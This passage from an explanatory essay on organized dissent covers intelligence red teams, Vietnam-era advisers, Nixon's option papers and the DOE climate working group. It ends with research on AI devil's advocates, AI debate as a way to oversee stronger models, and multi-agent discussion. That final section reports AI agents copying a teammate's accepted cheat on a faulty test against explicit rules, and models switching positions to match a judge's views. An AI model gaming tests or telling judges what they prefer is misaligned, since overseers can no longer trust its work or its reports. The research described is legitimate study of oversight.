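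WikiLeaks published two of the Red Cell's memos in 2010. One considered what might happen if foreign governments came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Such a memo explores a possibility without claiming that it is likely, so it can hardly turn out to be wrong. It may still be useful, but to show that, readers would have to say what they did differently because of it, and almost all of the Red Cell's readers are officials who cannot discuss what they read.

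The U.S. Congress wrote the idea of a red team into law in the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. The act requires the director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative analysis "as appropriate". An agency that seldom thinks it appropriate can therefore comply by doing very little. Red Teams, a blog that quotes a *Foreign Policy* article, repeats the common claim that every intelligence agency had to have a red team, but the act doesn't require that.

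Another, more substantive section of the law requires regular reviews of finished intelligence by someone who had no direct part in producing it. The reviewer should check whether a paper describes the reliability of its sources, expresses uncertainty properly, separates evidence from assumptions and considers alternatives where appropriate. This resembles the peer review that the Dutch and Israeli offices do, and it doesn't require anyone to pretend to disagree.

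Some organizations created their own red teams without a law requiring them to. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, set one up in April 2006 to challenge assumptions and anticipate unintended consequences. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had ordered its creation.

The legal duty was still in force in December 2025, but it is too vague to protect any particular office. In March 2025 the Pentagon announced that it was closing its Office of Net Assessment, which had compared American and foreign military strength since the 1970s, and would plan a new version around the department's current priorities. Though not a red team, the office funded research that challenged official beliefs, including the interviews with Soviet officers that undermined Team B's conclusions. The older model still attracts interest, and The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More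 Uncertain World* (2026) drew on the Red Cell for lessons about avoiding surprise, 25 years after the attacks that led to its creation.

### Do structured techniques help?

Instead of keeping a permanent critic, an agency can teach its analysts to criticize their own work. After the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, American intelligence agencies put more emphasis on structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures for checking one's reasoning. The CIA's handbook, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), includes devil's advocacy and a procedure called "Team A/Team B". These techniques are fairly easy to test, unlike most dissent offices.

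In *An Evidence-Based Evaluation of 12 Core Structured Analytic Techniques* (2017), Stephen Coulthart reviewed the research on each technique. He was more positive than most later researchers, and he thought devil's advocacy was among the techniques with reasonable support. But the experiments on devil's advocacy come mainly from business research, where researchers usually measured whether judges liked a recommendation. They are weak evidence on whether devil's advocacy would make an intelligence analyst's forecast more accurate.

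In *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018), Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued that nobody knew whether the techniques helped. Their main criticism is that each technique counters one bias but ignores the opposite one. Devil's advocacy is supposed to reduce overconfidence, for example, but an analyst who was right to be 90 percent sure may end up only 60 percent sure. Unless an agency tracks how accurate its judgments are, it can't tell a useful correction from an overcorrection. They also doubted that breaking a problem into many small judgments makes the final answer more reliable, because each judgment can add error.

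The best-studied technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst gives the most weight to evidence that fits some explanations and not others, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. In October 1973, the presence of Egyptian troops along the Suez Canal was consistent with both an exercise and a war, so it did little to help Israeli analysts choose between the two. The sudden departure of Soviet advisers' families was much harder to reconcile with an exercise.

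The method can mislead an analyst who only counts inconsistencies. Suppose two pieces of evidence are each 0.8 times as likely before a war as before an exercise, and a third is five times as likely before a war. If the three are independent, together they favor war by 0.8 × 0.8 × 5, or 3.2 to 1. But the table shows two marks against war and only one against an exercise, so counting favors the exercise. Heuer told analysts to consider how strong and reliable the evidence was, but the table makes counting tempting.

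Experiments have given little support to the analysis of competing hypotheses. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner et al., 2008) found that the technique reduced the tendency to favor evidence for one's existing view, but only among people with no experience in intelligence analysis. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or work as they liked. Those who had learned it did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

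Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami tested accuracy more directly in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). Analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four tribes, using statistics the researchers provided, so there was a correct answer. Analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than those who did not. The researchers then cut the error by 61 percent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and averaging the answers of several analysts.

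A puzzle with exact statistics is much tidier than a real intelligence question, and a table of evidence may have other benefits, such as showing a colleague how an analyst reached a conclusion. Still, averaging takes little effort, requires no one to play a part, and works because people make different mistakes. Obama could have done it in 2011 with the numbers his advisers had given him.

### Why famous cases mislead

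The evidence on every government office in this section is weaker than what even a modest experiment would provide. The most obvious reason is secrecy. Outsiders learn about a classified review when someone leaks it, an inquiry publishes it or a former official describes it, and former officials usually remember the times when they were right.

The record also overstates critics' value in some ways and understates it in others. Ignored warnings become famous after a disaster, which makes critics look wiser than they usually are. When a critic quietly persuades a general to drop a bad plan, the disaster never happens and nobody writes about it. False alarms are mostly forgotten too. Suppose that a red team objects to 36 out of 100 assessments, and that only ten of the 100 are wrong. It catches six of those ten and objects needlessly to 30 sound ones. A history of the team could accurately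 describe six impressive successes, even though 30 of its 36 objections were mistaken.

Even the accuracy of intelligence estimates is hard to measure. Abbot Smith, who worked on American national estimates, writes in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that he tried to count their right and wrong judgments and calculate a batting average, but this "proved to be impossible". A critic's record is even harder to measure, because it also depends on what the analysts would have written without the criticism.

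An agency could test whether a devil's advocate makes its analysis more accurate. When the Dutch office was reviewing dozens of papers a year, it could have chosen them at random from a larger pool, asked the analysts who wrote each one in the pool for a few numerical forecasts before and after the review period, and later compared the accuracy of the forecasts for reviewed and unreviewed papers. The comparison would not capture everything that a good critic does, and the agency would probably keep the results secret, but its director would know whether the reviews were improving accuracy.

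## How does organized dissent become a ritual?

Dissent has become a ritual when the meetings, memos and reviews continue but no decision depends on them. Even a critic who is right and has direct access to the leader can make no difference. This can happen because colleagues grow fond of the dissenter and stop listening, the options on paper are fake, readers get used to constant objections, or the leader picks critics who will support what he already wants.

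### The domesticated dissenter

George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, argued against escalation in Vietnam in 1964 and 1965. In October 1964 he wrote a 67-page memorandum attacking the assumptions behind American policy and sent it to Rusk, McNamara and Bundy. It did not reach President Johnson until late February 1965, when the White House aide Bill Moyers passed it on. By then Johnson had approved a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam. On July 21, Johnson had Ball make his case to the other senior advisers. Ball told them that the United States could not win a long war against guerrillas and should cut its losses. The others disagreed, and a week later Johnson announced that he was raising American forces in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000.

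James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, describes the "domestication of dissenters" in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). The dissenter wanted to stay in the government, and his colleagues wanted a clear conscience. Ball's colleagues therefore encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and invited him to speak from time to time as the war grew. This let Ball feel he had fought for what was right and the others feel they had given his side a full hearing. Johnson reportedly greeted Moyers, another doubter, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits he enjoyed it when his boss called him his "favorite dove". All three might be called domesticated dissenters, critics whose regular objections are expected and tolerated but have no effect.

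Thomson also explains why such people rarely fought harder or resigned. An official's most valuable asset is his reputation for effectiveness, and he can lose it by pressing a hopeless case. So he gives way on one issue to keep his influence on the next. Superiors also thought doubters were the best people to calm critics outside the government. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations for the war. Thomson had to prepare the White House pamphlet *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

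Johnson treated Vice President Hubert Humphrey more harshly than Ball. In February 1965 Humphrey tried to prevent the bombing of North Vietnam. According to an account cited in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the White House received his views coldly and shut him out of its inner councils for months, until he decided to "get back on the team". Ball may have fared better because he kept his opposition private.

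Ball believed what he said, so his dissent was authentic. He wrote in his memoirs that Johnson called him the devil's advocate so that outsiders who heard of his opposition would not think the administration was divided. He resented later suggestions that he had only been playing a part. If Nemeth's results apply, the label may have weakened his dissent, though the men in the room had known him for years and probably knew he meant it.

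Others think that Ball got a fair hearing and lost. In *The Irony of Vietnam: The System Worked* (1979), Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argue that American leaders heard the pessimists and knew that victory was unlikely, but went ahead because they thought losing South Vietnam would be worse. Gelb had earlier stressed these leaders' fear of the political consequences at home, and Betts (1983) drew on the book for a later essay. Ball could be right about the war and still lose this argument, because he also had to show that leaving would do less harm than staying.

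The July 1965 meeting fits this contrary view fairly well, since Ball had time to speak and senior officials answered him. Thomson's evidence is weaker on this point, because he watched much of the process from a more junior position and writes "I assume" when he describes how Ball felt. He also concedes that things might have gotten worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier. But the contrary view does not explain why a memorandum on the policy's basic assumptions took more than four months to reach the president, or show that anyone tested Ball's claims independently rather than just rebutting them.

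### One real option out of three

President Nixon's study memoranda were supposed to prevent departments from bringing him a single agreed recommendation. But the people who write an option paper can still control the result by putting the policy they want between two that no president could accept. George called this a "subterfuge" and cited several writers who had noticed such "straw man" options, including Destler and the diplomat Charles Yost. Kissinger joked in his memoirs that the classic choice was between nuclear war, present policy and surrender.

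The practice predated the Nixon administration. In November 1964 a working group drew up three courses of action for Vietnam. The United States could continue its present policy with occasional reprisals, bomb the North hard and fast, or increase the pressure gradually. Officials argued at length about these options, but none of the three was withdrawal. Thomson recalled a discussion in late 1964 of how heavy the bombing should be, which an assistant secretary of state settled by saying that the "orchestration should be mainly violins, but with periodic touches of brass".

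A false choice can be harder for a leader to notice than the lack of a choice, because a president who gets three recommendations may feel that he has compared alternatives and decided for himself. If he gets only one, he knows it and can send it back.

It can be hard to tell whether the outer options are straw men. The middle course is sometimes the best one, and an extreme option may be there because somebody wants it. The same system brought Nixon the proposal to renounce biological weapons. One practical check is to ask who in the government would be willing to carry out each option, and to have that person write it. If nobody is willing, the option is probably filler, or it needs the kind of outside advocate that George wanted his custodian to recruit.

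Nobody seems to have counted how many of Nixon's option papers had this fault. The evidence is Kissinger's joke and the testimony of officials and journalists, several of whom disliked the system. This shows that the trick was familiar, but not how often it worked.

### When everyone expects an objection

Simple arithmetic can show a different problem with an office whose job is to object. Suppose that an intelligence agency produces 1,000 assessments, of which 50 are wrong. One critic objects to every assessment. Another objects to 80 percent of the wrong ones and 20 percent of the sound ones.

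| | Critic who always objects | Selective critic |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 50 wrong assessments | 50 | 40 |
| Objections to the 950 sound assessments | 950 | 190 |
| Chance that an assessment is wrong if the critic objects | 50 in 1,000, or 5% | 40 in 230, or about 17% |
| Chance that it is wrong if the critic does not object | Never happens | 10 in 770, or about 1% |

An objection from the first critic leaves the chance of error at 5 percent, while one from the second, who objects selectively, more than triples it. When the selective critic stays silent, the chance of error falls to about 1 percent.

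An objection's value as evidence of error depends on how much more often the critic objects to wrong assessments than to sound ones. In this example the ratio is 80 to 20, or four to one, so an objection multiplies the odds of error by four, from 1:19 to 4:19. A critic who always objects has a ratio of one to one, so the objection leaves the odds of error unchanged.

Even the selective critic will look bad to most readers, because 190 of the 230 objections, about five in six, are false alarms. A leader who remembers this record will correctly conclude that the critic is usually wrong. But ignoring the next objection would be a mistake, because a 17 percent chance of error is worth checking when the assessment concerns a war. For an objection to mean an even chance of error, the critic would have to catch the same 80 percent of wrong assessments while objecting to only about 4 percent of the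 sound ones, which few human critics could do.

A critic who always objects can still inform a leader through the content of the objections. If the critic points out that there are swamps between the beach and the mountains, anyone can check the map, however often the critic has objected before. The objections should also be weaker when the assessment is sound, because there are fewer flaws to find, so a careful reader could learn something from their quality. But the leader would have to read every paper closely, and he has little reason to do so once he knows that an objection will come whatever the evidence.

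It is uncertain how much habituation has hurt real offices. Kuperwasser blamed it for the weak response to the Control Department's warnings in September 2023, but he was relying on his own knowledge of the system. Outsiders cannot do this calculation for the department because nobody has published how often it objected or how often the analysts turned out to be wrong. An office can make its objections more informative by agreeing in writing when it finds nothing wrong and by stating how likely it thinks an error is when it objects.

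### Dissent made to order

A leader can also commission dissent because he expects it to support him. Critics accuse Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, of doing this in 2025, when the Trump administration wanted to repeal the "endangerment finding". This was the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, and most federal climate rules rested on it.

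In late March 2025 Wright assembled a Climate Working Group of five researchers, all of whom had questioned the mainstream view of climate risk. They began work in early April and had until May 28 to deliver a draft. Their report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Christy, Curry and colleagues, 2025), came out in July, when the EPA proposed the repeal. The five accept that carbon dioxide warms the climate, but they argue that climate models exaggerate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good.

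The group's defenders stress its independence. Its members agreed to take part only if no official could edit their work, and Christy and colleagues write that the department kept this promise. Curry (2025), a climatologist, says she joined because she saw a chance to "set the record straight" for an important audience. She thinks earlier official assessments neglected natural variability and the benefits of carbon dioxide for plants. In a later post, *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, she argues that policymakers need to know where scientists disagree, and that official reports had hidden these disagreements behind a consensus. She also quotes the policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr., who found stronger and weaker claims in both the group's report and the main rebuttal. He thought the group had the better case in his own fields, emissions scenarios and extreme weather.

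More than 85 scientists wrote that rebuttal, which ran to over 400 pages, in a month. Dessler and Kopp (2025), in *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, summarize its main charges as selective citation, cherry-picked data and faulty or missing statistics. They calculate that nearly 11 percent of the DOE report's citations were to its authors' own work, compared with an average of 2.4 percent in the latest scientific assessment by the UN's climate panel. They also object that a group of five could not cover so many subjects competently.

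One dispute, over sea level rise, is specific enough to judge. The working group wrote that American tide gauges "in aggregate show no obvious acceleration." The critics replied that the group had not done a statistical test, and that such tests find acceleration when researchers combine the gauges' data. Curry answered with a new study in which about 95 percent of suitable locations showed no statistically significant acceleration. The critics have the better argument, because the group's claim was about the combined data, which can clearly show a change that is too small to detect at one gauge. On the larger question, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*.

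How the report was commissioned is more relevant to organized dissent than its scientific quality. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes emails that the government had to disclose. As a plaintiff, the fund chose the most damaging ones. On April 19 an Energy Department official told the group that its "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding. Five days later an official wrote that the EPA would wait for the work and "include it in its rulemaking". The administration therefore had a use for the report more than a month before the draft was due.

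None of these emails shows an official telling the authors what to conclude. The authors probably believed what they wrote, since they had been publishing similar views for years. But Wright did not need to control the text once he had chosen them. The same was true of the 1976 Team B panel on Soviet objectives, though its members at least had to debate the official analysts. The working group also dissented from scientists outside the administration, and its conclusions suited the officials who commissioned it. A devil's advocate for Wright would have argued for keeping the endangerment finding.

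Eight Energy Department employees reviewed the report before publication. Waldman (2026) reports in *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* that reviewers used words such as "misleading" and "unjustified". Curry called several of the reviews very useful and said the group made "a number of fairly minor changes" in response.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees that advise the government to have balanced membership and work in the open. The government replied that the group was exempt because it had only met to exchange facts or information. Judge William Young (2025) rejected this argument on September 17. He wrote that the group had recommended a new approach to climate policy, and that calling its work a mere review of the literature "borders on sophistry".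 He denied an injunction because the plaintiffs could still challenge the EPA's final decision.

The Justice Department later stopped contesting the violation, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. In his January 30, 2026 judgment, Young declared that the act had applied to the group and that releasing its records had remedied the plaintiffs' injury. Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* adds that he dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had violated the act. He did not rule on whether the report's science was right.

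The EPA repealed the endangerment finding on February 12 anyway. Pillion (2026), in *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal*, reports that the EPA left the citations to the group's work out of the final rule and argued instead that the Clean Air Act does not allow it to regulate emissions because of global climate change. The EPA kept its decision after dropping the scientific argument for it, as one would expect if the policy had come first, as critics say. But the agency's lawyers may simply have dropped an argument that had become a liability in court.

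Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, reports in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* that states, cities and environmental groups have challenged it and that their case was still pending in August 2026. He quotes their complaint that the EPA replaced the group's report with a new analysis, which used previously undisclosed methods and data to show that limits on vehicle emissions would be futile. If they are right, the public had less chance to criticize the new analysis than the original report.

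### How to tell ritual from use

It is fairly easy to check whether a leader must answer the critic in writing. The best evidence that written answers help is indirect and comes from Schweiger's experiments, where planners had to satisfy their critics. No experiment has tested written answers by a president or a general. The US National Climate Assessment requires its authors to publish a response to every substantive comment from the public and the National Academies, and Dessler and Kopp explain that independent editors check that the authors take the comments seriously. Yet Curry complains that official assessments ignored comments from people like her. Written answers can be evasive, but they let outsiders judge whether a complaint like hers is fair.

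Another sign that dissent has become a ritual is that, after an objection, nobody except the people who wrote the plan tests its premises again. Several of the failures in George's list support this, as does the Israeli army's decision in 2023 to let the people who wrote its assessment of Hamas re-examine their own work. This evidence comes mostly from disasters, where investigators were looking for such mistakes. A new test doesn't guarantee that the leader will use the results, as Trump's decision to attack Iran shows.

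The most direct sign that dissent has become a ritual is that plans never change in response to it. One unchanged plan is weak evidence, because a sound plan should survive criticism, but a long record is more informative. Suppose the selective critic in the table objects to 20 assessments and the leader changes none of them. Each had about an 83 percent chance of being sound, so if errors are independent, the chance that all 20 were sound is about 2 percent, and the leader is almost certainly ignoring some good objections. This is a hypothetical calculation, not a research finding, and governments don't publish the figures needed to apply it. A count of changes should also exclude trivial ones, such as corrected spelling and added references.

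The evidence is weakest and most mixed on who controls the critic's career. Critics seem bound to hold back if the person they criticize can demote them, and Humphrey's banishment shows that the danger is real. But the Control Department's historians found that the department worked better when the head of Aman trusted its chief, which is hard to combine with complete independence. The Energy Department's reviewers were blunt even though they worked for Wright, perhaps partly because the published report did not name them. In January 2026 the court ordered the government to disclose their names, so the next reviewers may be more careful.

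## What have experiments with AI critics and AI debaters found?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no career to protect, unlike a human critic, and will argue either side of a question on request. Researchers have added such models to human groups as devil's advocates, with small or uncertain effects on decisions. They have also had pairs of models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. These debates have helped judges more, especially when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Letting models discuss problems with each other has sometimes made their answers worse.

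### An AI critic in a human group

An early test used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, recruited 350 people online and put them in 120 groups of two or three. Each group read descriptions of eight criminal defendants, saw predictions from a separate program called RiskComp, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with relatively few earlier crimes out of RiskComp's training data. In the experiment, RiskComp was right only 37.5 percent of the time for these defendants, compared with 62.5 percent for the others.

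Some groups had no AI critic. In the rest, the critic opposed either the majority's first opinion or RiskComp's prediction. It either posted three short objections at the start or took part in the whole discussion, replying whenever someone argued for the position it had to attack.

Only one of these four versions, the one that took part throughout and argued against RiskComp's prediction, made groups significantly more accurate. The improvement was small, about 0.14 standard deviations, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). If none of the four versions had any effect, the chance that at least one would produce a p-value this low is about 17 percent, assuming the comparisons are independent. The gain came mainly on the kinds of defendants RiskComp was trained on, although groups most needed a critic of RiskComp for the other kinds. The two versions that argued against the majority's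 opinion, as an ordinary devil's advocate does, had no significant effect.

The groups with the most successful critic were the most accurate, but they rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. Human groups in the management experiments also disliked organized conflict that improved their work, so replacing the human critic with a machine does not seem to remove the discomfort.

Researchers later asked whether AI could help someone who already disagrees. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposed an AI devil's advocate that would present a group member's dissent as its own. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 96 Koreans in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group had to choose a team leader in one task and a contractor in the other. The instructions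 pushed the seniors toward a safe choice and the junior toward a bold one. The seniors also decided whether the junior would get a bonus, which made disagreeing with them feel risky.

Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In one version, the AI posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In the other, the junior could also write privately to the AI, which reworded the message and posted it as its own. The seniors did not know about these private messages.

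On a seven-point scale, junior participants rated the overall experience at 3.79 on average without AI, 4.92 when the AI made its own counterarguments, and 2.92 when it could relay theirs. Their feeling that they could safely disagree barely changed when the AI made its own counterarguments, but it fell from 4.25 to 3.17 when the AI could relay theirs, even though the researchers had designed that version to protect them.

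Interviews suggest why. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Juniors lost nothing when seniors ignored an argument that the AI had produced itself, but when the argument came from a junior, that junior knew their own view had been ignored. The private channel made authentic dissent look contrived, so it may have had the same disadvantage as the role-players in Nemeth's experiments. To test this, the researchers would have needed to show seniors the same message under the junior's name.

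The seniors also noticed that the AI changed its position as the group's consensus changed, which made it seem merely contrary. Across the experiment, about 80 percent of final decisions matched the seniors' preference. The tasks had no correct answer, and only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, so the experiment is better evidence of how a junior feels in such a meeting than of whether the group chooses well.

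### Two AI advocates before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. The researchers assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

To separate the benefit of opposition from the benefit of getting any advice at all, researchers compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and takes questions from the judge. They usually assign the answer at random, so the adviser is wrong about half the time. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that his team introduced this comparison in an experiment with human debaters, including half of New York University's debate team. The judges, who had not read the story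 that the questions were about, did significantly better with two debaters than with one consultant.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave AI debaters the information needed to answer the questions but withheld it from the judges. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. Judges that were themselves models were right 76 percent of the time after a debate and 48 percent without help. These gains are very large, but part of them must come from hearing advisers who knew the material, and a single honest adviser could also have provided that benefit. Anthony Fleming, who repeated the experiment on a small scale, reports that judges did better with debate than with a consultant in both the original and the replication.

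Khan and colleagues found that making AI debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth in their setting, despite the worry that better debaters would be better at misleading people. A debater with the right answer can benefit more from skill than one with the wrong answer, because it has more evidence to work with. This may not hold when neither side has much evidence.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, with weaker models standing in for human judges. On every task, judges did better with debate than with a single consultant arguing for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate showed a clear benefit only on reading questions where the debaters had seen a text that the judge had not. Results on the other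 tasks were mixed. Two advocates may therefore add little when they know no more than the judge.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already had opinions. Their 68 human judges decided whether factual claims about COVID-19 were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease, and half were skeptical of those views. Each judge gave an initial answer, then questioned either two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing an assigned side. The models had relevant scientific sources to cite.

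Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent, so final accuracy was about ten points higher with two advocates than with one. The gap was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views, but about half of it arose because the single adviser reduced their accuracy. Skeptical judges became more accurate with both methods, and the 4.7-point difference between the methods was not statistically significant.

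Debate also gave judges a better idea of how likely they were to be right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A lower score is better, and always saying "50 percent" scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates. After hearing a single adviser, they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always said "50 percent."

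The comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage because that adviser was wrong half the time, and few people would keep an adviser like that. The table shows the results of the 448 single-adviser sessions.

| Judge's first answer | Adviser's position | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |
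| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |

A wrong adviser persuaded about half of the judges to give up a correct answer, but a right adviser was very useful. When the rows are combined, judges ended up right 84 percent of the time when the adviser was right and 37 percent when the adviser was wrong. At those rates, a single adviser who was right 70 percent of the time would have left judges about as accurate as debate did. One who was right 90 percent of the time would have made them right about 79 percent of the time, well ahead of debate.

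This rough calculation assumes that judges would respond to a better adviser in the same way, and that the claims a good adviser gets wrong are no harder than the others. Still, it shows that the case for two AI advocates depends heavily on how often a single adviser would be wrong or dishonest. But when Kenton and colleagues let the models choose which answer to defend, wrong answers still convinced the judges less often in debates than in consultancy. Debate may therefore protect a judge from some mistakes even when the adviser is trying to pick the right answer.

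### Does a model argue better for the side it favors?

Researchers assigned the sides in most of these debates. Nemeth's work on people might suggest that assigned arguments are weaker. If so, an AI advocate would do better on the side it would have chosen itself. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

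The researchers started with 300 questions without a factual answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each model every question five times, took its most common answer as its "belief", and checked whether it gave the same answer to a reworded version. They dropped any question on which a model was inconsistent, which left 145. They call this way of measuring beliefs relatively weak.

In the main test, every pair of models debated every question, and each model argued both sides. A fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the judge. All four debaters won more often when they argued for the answer they had given beforehand. The same was true when a single model tried to persuade the judge without an opponent.

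This looks like an AI version of the advantage of authentic dissent, but the judge's views could also explain it. The judge picked the same side of a given question in about 85 percent of its verdicts, whoever was arguing, and Carro and colleagues think its prior views played a substantial part. If the debaters tend to share those views, each will win more often on the side it favors, even if it argues that side with no more conviction.

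A second test fits this explanation. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that a single model had written for and against the answer that model favored. Without being told which was which, it rated the arguments against the favored answer as clearer and more relevant. So the models did not write visibly worse arguments for positions they disfavored. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a disfavored position may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people, though they doubt that the comparison applies to machines. The experiment had no human judges with evenly divided opinions, who would provide a better test.

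The models in the experiment also adapted to their audience. Before some debates, the researchers described the judge as someone likely to disagree with a model's earlier answer, then let the model choose its side. The models frequently switched to the side the judge would prefer, but rarely switched without the description. A leader who lets an AI advocate pick its own position, hoping for more authentic dissent, could therefore hear his own views repeated if the model has information about them.

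When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings, probably because the first speaker had no chance to answer the last argument. Having both sides write at the same time, as the researchers did in another version, is an easy way to reduce this advantage.

### When models discuss a problem with each other

Another kind of experiment, usually called multi-agent debate, has no human judge and no assigned sides. *Debate or Vote* (2025) describes the procedure. Each model first answers a question independently, then the models read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The final answer typically comes from a majority vote. A vote can improve accuracy without any discussion, just as averaging analysts' estimates can, so a group of models outperforming a single model does not show that arguing helped.

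*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) compared results with and without discussion. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, discussion lowered accuracy in every group of models tested. Even groups with more strong models than weak ones did not reliably gain from discussion.

Unlike people working on a hidden profile, models answering the same multiple-choice question all receive the same text. They may have learned different things in training, but none has a private document to contribute. This fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that debate helped most clearly when the debaters had read something the judge had not.

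Vaid's experiments from November 2026, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, show how strongly current models can influence one another. Vaid gave AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act on their own, programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass that test and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified. About 80 percent of the 20,111 agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

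This model cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone. When the team's shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the code, 94 percent of agents cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

The experiments also tested dissent by having an honest agent post a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. When one teammate had cheated and the record did not show whether the system had accepted the code, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. The second warning helped even though the first had already pointed out the problem.

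Warnings worked much less well once the system had approved the cheat. In a separate comparison, agents given the same warning cheated 20 percent of the time when the record showed no verdict and 82 percent of the time when it labeled the cheat as accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had later reversed the acceptance reduced cheating only from 96 to 68 percent.

Cheating on a faulty test is different from accepting a false belief about an enemy's plans. The agents may also have copied the cheat because it showed them how to pass the test, rather than out of deference to the group. But this cannot explain why the label made such a difference, since the code was identical. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that they copied the cheat because it had been accepted.

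Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. All the OpenAI models that Vaid tested became more likely to cheat, as did two small open models. But Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. The results therefore don't show that one company's models resist such pressure in general.

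### How often do different models make the same mistake?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether using models from different companies guarantees some independence. They used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on the public leaderboard Helm, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on another run by the company Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong, the researchers counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer.

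| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Expected if they guessed among the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

One way to look for errors is to ask two models the same question and see whether they disagree. On the Helm figures, this check would miss 60 percent of the cases in which both models are wrong, because they give the same wrong answer.

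Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. But the most accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The two most accurate models may therefore be less independent as advisers than two weaker ones.

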